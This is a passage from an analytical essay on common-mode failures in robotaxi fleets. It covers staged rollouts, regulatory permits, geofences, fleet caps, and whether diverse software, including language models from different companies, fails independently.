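The stages reliably catch frequent defects and usually miss rare ones. After full release, the rarest defect in the table would cause a failure about every ten days. Stages are also much less effective for a small fleet. A company with 4,000 vehicles that used the same percentages would have stages of 4, 40 and 400 vehicles, and only a 4 percent chance of seeing the 1-in-100,000 defect before full release.

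Waymo's school-bus defect was more frequent than that, with about one known incident per 13,000 vehicle-days. Having a 95 percent chance of seeing it would have required about 39,000 vehicle-days. If 300 cars had run the new version for the 26 days between its release in August 2025 and its broad deployment, they would have had about a 45 percent chance of showing the defect at least once, and someone would still have had to recognise it. A rollout staged in July would have met hardly any school buses.

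A defect causes far fewer incidents if engineers catch it early in a rollout. In the earlier example, a 1-in-100,000 defect caused about 203 incidents in a fleet of a million vehicles. If only 10,000 of those vehicles had the new version when engineers recognised the defect, it would have caused about five incidents, or three with an immediate rollback.

The 3/r rule applies only to scattered triggers, which each vehicle meets independently. A thousand cars driving in one city for one day are exposed to a thousand vehicle-days of traffic but only one day of the city's weather, power supply and mobile network. If a city has a major power cut once every three years on average, a company must operate there for about nine years to have a 95 percent chance of meeting one, whether it has ten cars or 10,000.

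Staged rollouts work extremely well against faults that appear as soon as the software arrives. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1,000 computers first, the file could have crashed at most 1,000 before anyone noticed, instead of about 8.5 million.

### Permit stages in California

The law can also require a staged rollout. Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying to deploy its vehicles commercially. Cars and other light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy trucks 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer must also submit a safety case.

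By the power calculation, 50,000 miles is very little. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a driver at that rate has an 83 percent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Software with three times that crash rate would still have a 57 percent chance. A driver at the human rate would have to cover about 800,000 miles to have a 95 percent chance of at least one injury crash. The requirement can therefore exclude systems that make frequent mistakes, but it can't show that a system drives as well as a person.

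### Letting safe operation license growth

A company that enlarges its fleet after a good record is using past safety as evidence of future safety. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation a record without mishaps can justify, which they call the confidence horizon.

In the simplest version, an assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, nobody knows how often it causes a mishap. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would have got through its past operation without a mishap, and let k be the ratio of future to past operation. The probability of getting through the future period too is

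[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

The method uses whichever value of x makes this probability lowest. For P = 0.92 and k = 5, that value is about 0.7, which corresponds to a fault rare enough that it has probably stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. The probability is then slightly over 95 percent. An assessor who is 92 percent sure that the system has no dangerous fault can therefore be 95 percent confident that it will operate without a mishap for five times as long as it already has.

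The horizon is shorter on the calendar if the fleet is growing. When vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the present total takes √6 ≈ 2.45 times as long as the fleet has been running. The horizon is then another 1.45 times the period so far. For 95 percent confidence, the figures are:

| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Further time for a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of time so far |
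|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |

The amount of operation permitted depends heavily on the initial judgment. Raising that judgment from 92 to 93 percent doubles the amount, and few assessors could defend a number that precise.

In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted site for 24 months without a mishap. With k = 5, those 120 vehicle-months justify 600 more. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, it will use up the 600 in about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, it always has at least 15.4 months before its justified vehicle-months run out. A regulator could use this calculation to approve growth in steps without capping the fleet's final size.

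The method can pool records from all the vehicles because they run the same software, but it assumes that the failure probability stays the same. Bishop and colleagues think this assumption can hold for a vehicle with a simple task in a mine or factory, where engineers avoid changing critical software. For cars on public roads, it holds only for short periods between updates, unless the company can show that a change didn't make the system less safe. The method also stops working after the first mishap, because there is no confidence left to extend. Even a fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have a mishap if it drives far enough.

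Robotaxis have too many ordinary crashes for this method, but it could apply to rarer events, such as 100 injury crashes from a single cause. Waymo has had no such event in 271 million driverless miles. Under this method, someone who was 90 percent sure from the start that the software could not cause one would be 95 percent confident that none will occur in the next 813 million miles. That calculation assumes that the software never changes and that such events are independent from mile to mile, and neither assumption holds.

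Prior beliefs matter just as much for proving a low crash rate. A RAND Corporation analysis found that a fleet needs to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to establish with 95 percent confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Strigini (2021) points out that a hundred vehicles driving continuously at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) calculate that the requirement falls to 69 million miles for an assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and rises to 476 million for one who is only 10 percent confident of that.

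### Geofences around floods and freeways

After one of its cars drove into floodwater in April 2026, Waymo used a geofence as a temporary remedy. It barred the fleet from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to its recall report to NHTSA.

A geofence's effectiveness depends on how well the operator can predict where a hazard will be. Freeways are easier to exclude than flooded streets because their locations are fixed. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

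In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers who had opted in to new features, and it planned to include others gradually, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The first known construction-zone error came 150 days after the launch.

Similar errors followed Waymo's software update of June 2026, and on 11 November the DMV barred its driverless cars from all California freeways. The agency cited the construction-zone errors near Burlingame and a car that had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones with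 workers present. It will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work, including that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

The DMV's reason comes close to an argument about shared defects. The agency objected that the same behaviour had recurred after a correction, then restricted the whole fleet on one type of road while still allowing it on city streets. It did not claim that Waymo's cars crash more often than people do, and Waymo said its recent construction-zone errors involved no collisions or injuries.

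The DMV had gained this power only that April. Under its 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It can now also reduce the number of vehicles, restrict the areas, road types, weather conditions or hours in which they operate, or require a person in the car.

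The new rules also let local emergency officials draw a temporary geofence. Within two minutes of receiving the geofence message, a company must direct its cars to leave the area. This could have helped during the San Francisco power cut, but only with cars that could still move. Every car in the area receives the message at once, so a mistake in how the cars respond to it would be a new common-mode failure.

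### What a geofence hides

A geofence also prevents a company from discovering defects that appear only in conditions outside it. If a car never drives on ice, no number of vehicle-days will reveal that it brakes badly there. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles before it offered freeway rides, but mostly off freeways, where it couldn't discover whether its cars would enter a closed freeway lane.

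When the company expands the geofence, a defect that the old boundary kept hidden can affect every car now in the fleet. Suppose the defect causes one failure per 10,000 vehicle-days of freeway driving. If 100 cars start using freeways, there will be a failure about every 100 days, but if 4,000 start at once, there will be one about every two and a half days. It is therefore safer to treat a new road type or city as a new release and repeat the rollout stages, even if the software is the same.

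Some of the evidence from a vehicle's earlier driving still counts after its operating conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. Adverse situations make up 14 percent of its driving in the first period and 9 percent in the second, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the second period is no more dangerous than the first. In this example, 1,000 situations without a failure in autumn and winter are worth about as much as 120 in spring and summer.

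So even when the new conditions are probably easier, the old record counts for only about an eighth of its length. A company expanding from city streets to freeways, or from Phoenix to a city with snow, usually has no good reason to think the new conditions are easier. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, also warn that seemingly cautious assumptions about such changes can still lead to overconfidence.

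A legal boundary can be much wider than the area a company uses. In November 2025 the California DMV allowed Waymo to drive in the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo did not expand its service across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego until August 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Regulators can also slow an expansion. In February 2024, a week after Waymo's first recall, the California Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's plans for Los Angeles and Sunnyvale for up to 120 days, The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) reported.

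### Legal caps on fleet size

A cap limits exposure most directly, but the best-known caps have little to do with shared software. A vehicle without a steering wheel or mirrors can't meet some American safety standards, so its manufacturer needs an exemption. Federal law limits most such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months. Congress chose that number long before robotaxis existed, presumably to keep departures from the standards rare, though the statute includes no rationale for it.

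In July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel, an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reported that it was the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. Zoox could have 5,000 vehicles running the same software by the end of that period. Waymo's cars have ordinary controls and don't need an exemption, so the cap doesn't apply to its fleet of about 4,000. A regulator trying to limit common-mode failures would count the vehicles running the same software, whatever controls they have.

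The US government wants to relax the limit. In a letter that month, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps" and make safety management systems mandatory. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2017, would have raised the cap in steps to 25,000, 50,000 and then 100,000 vehicles a year. This would have resembled a staged rollout, except that the cap would have risen on a schedule rather than in response to evidence.

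A new SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would let the transportation secretary set reasonable limits on the number of vehicles in commercial testing, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). It was still pending in June. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes a separate bill on automated trucks, which a House committee approved 62 to 2 in May. That bill would require a safety case showing that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, which is a margin of one in the terms of premise 5.

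A 2022 EU regulation allowed fully automated vehicles to be approved only in small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of each type a year. Small-series approval exists for manufacturers that make too few vehicles to justify the full procedure. The cap is there to stop larger manufacturers from using it as a short cut, not to limit correlated failures.

A bill in Washington, DC would set a much lower cap of 200 vehicles per operator (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). The bill also covers workers' rights and wheelchair access. A less prominent provision would let the city set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles, which may do more to address common-cause failures. In the earlier illustration of the San Francisco power cut, one remote operator for every 25 of the 3,000 cars would have been enough to answer the 117 requests a minute.

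### Cruise's halved fleet

In August 2023, days after Cruise received permission to run a commercial service around the clock in San Francisco, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise then halved its fleet at the DMV's request. The California State Assembly calls this a voluntary reduction, which the DMV negotiated because its only formal option was to suspend or revoke the permit. Other accounts often describe it as an order.

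Halving a fleet halves the number of cars that can freeze at once, so it was a sensible response to blocked streets. It did much less about the most important defect, the rule for pulling over that led one of the remaining cars to drag a woman along the road that October. All the remaining cars still had that rule, so halving the fleet halved the chance of such a crash in any given month without making each car any less dangerous.

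The DMV then withdrew Cruise's permits for driverless cars over concerns about the company's honesty as well as its cars' driving. Cruise had allegedly misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the dragging. A regulator can't use a company's reports to decide when to enlarge its fleet if it doesn't trust those reports.

Pony.ai's defect came to light in a much smaller fleet. In October 2021, a tiny rounding discrepancy caused the software in one of its test cars to flag the car's location as wrong. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. The DMV revoked the company's permit for driverless testing, and the recall that followed covered only three vehicles.

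The DMV's new reporting rules should make simultaneous failures easier to study. Companies must report any car immobilised in a traffic lane and whether others from the same manufacturer were immobilised at the same time. But a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, so fewer than 64 of the 1,593 prolonged stops in the San Francisco power cut would qualify.

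### What limits on exposure cost

Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News in 2025 that self-driving vehicles "need to be held to a higher standard" and that companies must introduce them properly before they become widespread. The second demand is easier to meet because a company can slow its expansion immediately, although doing so has drawbacks.

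Staging a release usually does little harm. Suppose a new version would reduce injury crashes by 10 percent from Waymo's published rate, and a million vehicles each drive 30 miles a day. Holding the version back from most of them for 30 days would allow about 60 injury crashes that it would have prevented. Now suppose the version might have a fault that makes every vehicle fail as soon as it is installed, and that one failure in 100 injures someone. If it has the fault, releasing it to the whole fleet at once would cause 10,000 injury crashes, while releasing it first to 1,000 vehicles would cause about ten. Staging is worthwhile if more than about one release in 165 has such a fault.

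A permanent cap does far more harm. If it keeps 4,000 robotaxis off the road and each would have driven 40,000 miles a year, there would be about 500 more injury crashes a year, based on Waymo's figures and assuming that average local drivers cover those miles instead. The number would be lower if some passengers took a bus or stayed at home. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a defect that crashes a tenth of the vehicles, the cap prevents about four crashes a year on average, which only someone with a strong aversion to large events could consider a good trade.

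Pressure for a cap may also come from mistakenly judging safety by the total number of crashes rather than the crash rate. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but its crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

A geofence reduces service less than a fleet-size cap because the cars can keep driving elsewhere. But Engadget points out that the freeway ban may make rides in California longer and more expensive. Passengers who stay with Waymo will also spend more time on streets with intersections and pedestrians.

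All of these limits also slow the discovery of defects. An operator limited to the 200 vehicles of the Washington bill would need about four years for a 95 percent chance of seeing a defect that occurs once in 100,000 vehicle-days, unless it ran the same software in other cities. Under the freeway ban, driverless cars reveal no freeway defects. Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. With 50 such cars, it would need 600 days for the same chance of seeing a defect that occurs once in 10,000 vehicle-days, but the specialist could brake before the car reached the construction workers.

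## Running different software as protection

Caps and staged rollouts limit how many vehicles run the same program at once. A city with 4,000 robotaxis could get a similar limit without reducing its fleet if four companies each supplied 1,000 cars running their own software. Whether this works depends on how often separately written programs make the same mistakes.

Since the 1970s, engineers have studied whether running different software protects against shared failures, because a technique called N-version programming depends on it. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the machine runs all the versions and takes a majority vote.

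### Why separately written programs fail together

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that even perfectly separate teams should not expect independent failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the model. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a newly written program fails on it. On any given input two separate programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the programs meet in use,

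P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If the two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be only E[θ]². The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real task. The algebra is the same as for the two cooling pumps, with hard inputs in place of harsh conditions.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs, and both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on only 0.001² = 0.000001, so they fail together 100 times as often as they would under that assumption. A second program is still useful because joint failures are ten times rarer than failures of one program,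 but full independence would have made them a thousand times rarer.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, so in principle two programs can fail together less often than independent ones. If 1 percent of inputs are hard for method A and a different 1 percent are hard for method B, the programs never fail together. But if the methods share half of their hard inputs, joint failures are 50 times as common as independence predicts. The joint failure rate would match that prediction only if the methods shared one in a hundred of their hard inputs.

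A method chosen for being different may also be worse. If programs written with method B fail half the time on half of method A's hard inputs, an A program and a B program fail together on 0.00025 of inputs, more often than two A programs do. Nobody can calculate this in advance for a real pair, because estimating the difficulty of each input would take many separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure how often a particular pair fails together rather than assume it.

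### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

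Six of the programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting systems made from three of the programs were still about ten times as reliable as single programs on average, although some were less reliable than some single programs.

Supporters of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avizienis, one of its inventors, objected that the students had not followed the technique's development rules closely enough for a fair test. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent and had never claimed that the technique was useless. Their reply is fair, but many engineers, especially in the United States, have cited the experiment as a reason not to use different versions at all.

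*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The researchers made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

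Most of the failing programs had the same geometry mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many did so by calculating the circle that passes through all three. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle will contain them. The mistake appeared in programs by different agents in all three languages.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. However, one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, while the other 47 averaged about 173. So voting mainly protected against that one program. It helped much less with the mistake that many programs shared, because two wrong programs outvote a correct one.

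### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shock.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With a separate, equally accurate ranking, it would often get that ranking's first choice, who is a better candidate on average. They prove that under two fairly natural conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each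 firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, in a more general version of the model, firms acting in their own interest still achieve at least half of the best possible total.

The result also doesn't apply directly to road vehicles. The firms do worse because they compete for the same candidates, whereas one robotaxi's correct decision about a cyclist doesn't make the next robotaxi's decision worse. If every car runs the most accurate program available, each car is as accurate as it would be alone. The case for different driving software therefore has to rest on the risk of large events.

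### How often language models share an error

Software companies rarely publish comparisons of their failures, but researchers can put the same questions to many language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Their models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three recent models from different companies.

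| Study | Models | What they measured | Result | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 71 | Same wrong answer when two models are both wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 | Same wrong answer when two models are both wrong | 42% | 13% |
| Kohli | 9 | Questions out of 1,000 that all the models get wrong | 51 | Fewer than 1 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 | Questions that two models both get wrong | About 5% | About 0.6% |

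The last row follows from error rates of 7 to 9 percent and the finding that the three models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. It is the most relevant row for a backup system because it measures how often the second system fails when the first one does, which here was about 60 percent of the time.

Buying models from different companies made little difference to how closely their errors were correlated. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three models from Google. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. Competition to build the best model may therefore make models more alike.

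Correlation also limits what a larger panel can achieve. If n models have an average error correlation r, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent models. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. However, Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and many of the questions were ones on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

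Voting among different models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one.

Some combinations of models are much more independent than others. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download. Adding five of these smaller models to six leading ones doubled the number of effectively independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the smaller models were less accurate, so the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies.

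Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared failures than the company's name. They compressed texts from 38 models in pairs, because texts with common patterns should compress well together. The least similar pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance predicts, but their excess agreement was about half that of the most similar pairs.

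*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. This supports the weaker form of premise 3, that people's errors depend on each other less than machines' do. But the human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and a very surprising event can make almost any group of forecasters wrong in the same direction.

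Partial independence can still help people whom a system misjudges. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers with the same job description, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If all 20 used one model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20 percent got none, and with unrelated random rankings it would be 0.3 percent. Some of those 20 percent may have been poor candidates whom the models rightly ranked low.

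None of these studies tested driving software. Robotaxi companies collect much of their own data with their own sensors, so their programs may be less alike than language models. The problem is more immediate for AI agents, because two rival products may run on the same provider's model.

### A second system in the same vehicle

One way to use different programs is to put two in each car and let either one stop it. In the worked example, the car then fails to stop for a hazard only if both programs miss it, which happens one-tenth as often as a miss by a single program. Littlewood and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a second program prevented about 70 percent of the first one's failures.

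Airbus uses different software versions in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for the 777, because the software teams would have had to talk less with the system engineers, and those conversations help to catch errors in the requirements. This is a serious objection. Waymo's rule about when a car should ask for confirmation at a dark traffic signal, for example, suited a small fleet better than a large one, and a second team writing software to the same rule would have reproduced the problem.

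Even identical copies of a program can sometimes protect against failure if their inputs differ slightly. In one line of computers that ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software, the second copy kept the system running through 82 percent of software failures. But when researchers slightly altered inputs that had caused some of Knight and Leveson's programs to fail, the chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99 percent, depending on the fault.

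A car also needs a safe response when its two systems disagree. In a nuclear plant, either system can shut down the reactor, which is usually the safe choice, but a car that stops whenever its systems disagree may stop in a freeway lane. If each system independently raises one false alarm every 10,000 miles, the car will stop needlessly about twice in that distance.

The larger problem for a fleet is that every car runs the same two programs, so an input that makes both fail in one car can make both fail in all of them. A second program makes such an event rarer, but it doesn't limit how many cars fail.

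### Several suppliers in one city

Using different suppliers limits the number of cars that one defect can reach. Fleet B has 10,000 vehicles and a 1 percent chance each year of a defect that crashes a tenth of them. Suppose instead that four suppliers each provide 2,500 vehicles, and each supplier's software has the same 1 percent chance of such a defect.

| Arrangement | Average crashes per year | Chance of a year with a defect | Chance of 400 or more crashes |
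|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Four suppliers, separate defects | 10 | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| Four suppliers, a tenth of the risk common to all | 10 | 3.6% | 0.15% |

Bad years are almost four times as common with four suppliers, but most of them have about 250 crashes instead of 1,000. In the last row, each supplier's 1 percent chance of a defect combines a 0.9 percent chance of a defect of its own and a 0.1 percent chance of one that all four share. Even then, years with 400 or more crashes are about one-seventh as common as with one supplier. Using four suppliers therefore still protects the fleet when they share some errors, whereas a backup inside the car loses most of its value if it usually fails along with the main system.

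The average is 10 crashes in every row. A regulator who worries about large events can therefore reduce them without demanding a lower error rate from any car. If an event with n crashes is weighted by n², the average weighted harm per year falls from 10,000 with one supplier to 2,500 with several suppliers whose defects are all separate, or to 3,250 if they share some defects.

Different software is less useful against causes outside the cars, such as a power cut. Separate remote assistance centres would at least keep all the cars from waiting in the same queue.

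The main drawback of running different software is that each program gets less use. According to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers need about 46,000 consecutive failure-free demands to be 99 percent confident that a program fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. If a fleet runs four programs, they need that many for each one.

Defects with scattered triggers also cause more incidents in total. In the earlier repair example, the company recognises a defect after three incidents and then takes 20 days to repair every vehicle. If every program has one such defect of its own, the total number of incidents is:

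| Vehicles in the city or country | One program | Four programs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 203 | 212 |

With 4,000 vehicles, four suppliers must each learn from three incidents, so the total number of incidents more than triples. With a million vehicles, most incidents happen during the repair, and dividing the fleet adds only about 4 percent. Using several suppliers therefore causes a much smaller proportional increase in incidents when fleets are large, which is also when a single defect could reach the most vehicles.

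Companies could recover some of the lost experience by sharing records of dangerous situations. One company's near miss at a closed freeway lane could then become a test for every other company's software. They would have to be careful about sharing more than that, since programs trained on the same data may start to make the same mistakes.
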